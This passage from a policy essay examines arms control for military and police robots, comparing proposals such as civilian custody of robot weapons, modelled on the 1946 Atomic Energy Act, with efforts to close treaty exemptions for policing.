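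*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control now. They have valuable knowledge, as the physicists did, but they work for competing companies in several countries. Their employers may also need them less as AI does more of the research. The lesson from the physicists therefore carries over only partly, and may not hold for long.

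Weapons treaties often leave out policing, and Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want to change that. The clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* warns that governments will use these weapons in law enforcement and border control as well as war. Both groups base their case on human rights law, which suits this danger well because it also applies in peacetime. But the expert group with the November 2026 mandate works under a convention that does not cover riots, so its rules would probably leave out policing too.

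There is no good example of states closing an exemption for police, but they may have a better chance with robots than they had with tear gas. Police already used tear gas widely when diplomats negotiated the chemical weapons treaty. Very few police forces use armed robots, so fewer have a reason to defend an exemption.

| Lesson | Proposed today by | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Separate custody of weapons from command | Forethought, in a related form | Partly |
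| Limit a recognisable act | Vaynman and Volpe, the UN human rights chief | Well |
| Build in inspection from the start | Scher and colleagues, Forethought | Well at home, poorly between rivals |
| Make technical experts a political force | *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Zaidi and Dafoe | Partly |
| Close the policing exemption | Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic | Well in principle, but without a successful precedent |

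### A police robot fleet under the 1946 rules

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the armed forces prepared to use the bombs, but civilians kept them unless the President ordered a transfer. A city might split control of police robots the same way. If it had 300 patrol robots and 20 weapons that fit them, a civilian board would own the robots, store the weapons in its own building and hold the codes that unlock them. The police would send the robots on patrol, and the mayor could order the board to hand over weapons.

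| Situation | What happens | Does the split hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A gunman is shooting from a building | Police ask for one weapon, and the board releases and records it | Yes, with some delay |
| The mayor wants armed robots at a protest | The board must obey, but its members know and can alert the council or a court | Weakly |
| Police want weapons at every station for emergencies | The board agrees, and later requests grow | Less each year |
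| The mayor sends 300 unarmed robots to surround the protesters | Police already command the robots | No |
| Someone installs software that ignores the codes | The weapons work without the board's approval, if someone can get them | Only while the weapons stay locked away |

Separating custody of a weapon from its use works best when the weapon is an object that somebody has to fetch, as the early atomic bombs were. A patrol robot can leave the building by itself. Hangzhou's traffic robots move between set positions without remote control for eleven hours a day, and police teams can dispatch them from a central platform, according to AsiaOne. If the police control that platform, a civilian board's ownership of the robots makes little difference. The board would also need to control the platform and the software updates.

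A law on armed robots would also need to cover everyone who operates them. Haiti's task force includes contractors and sits outside the National Police's normal oversight, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. The Atomic Energy Act avoided this problem by making the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country. A law on armed robots could likewise apply to the robots themselves, whoever held them.

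Even a well-designed board would replace only part of the protection the city loses when robots take over from officers who could refuse orders. Suppose the mayor gives an unlawful order to break up a protest, and carrying it out takes at least 200 of the city's 300 officers. If each officer independently has a 60 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that enough of them will obey is about 1 per cent. Now suppose robots do the work and three board members must all approve. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of approving, the mayor succeeds about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The board would need nine members, all of whom had to approve, to bring the risk back to about 1 per cent.

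Real people influence one another, so officers might well obey or refuse together. A mayor who appoints the board can also choose loyal members, and getting nine approvals would take too long when someone is shooting. The city could let the board release one weapon quickly, require approval from the elected council and a judge to release more, and make each release expire after a day. The 1946 Act put no such limits on transfers, which is one reason civilian custody eroded.

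None of this would stop a mayor willing to seize the platform by force. Lilienthal's panel had no way to prevent the seizure of atomic plants either, and relied on other countries having their own plants. Citizens would need something similar, such as courts and police officers who did not depend on the robots the mayor had taken.
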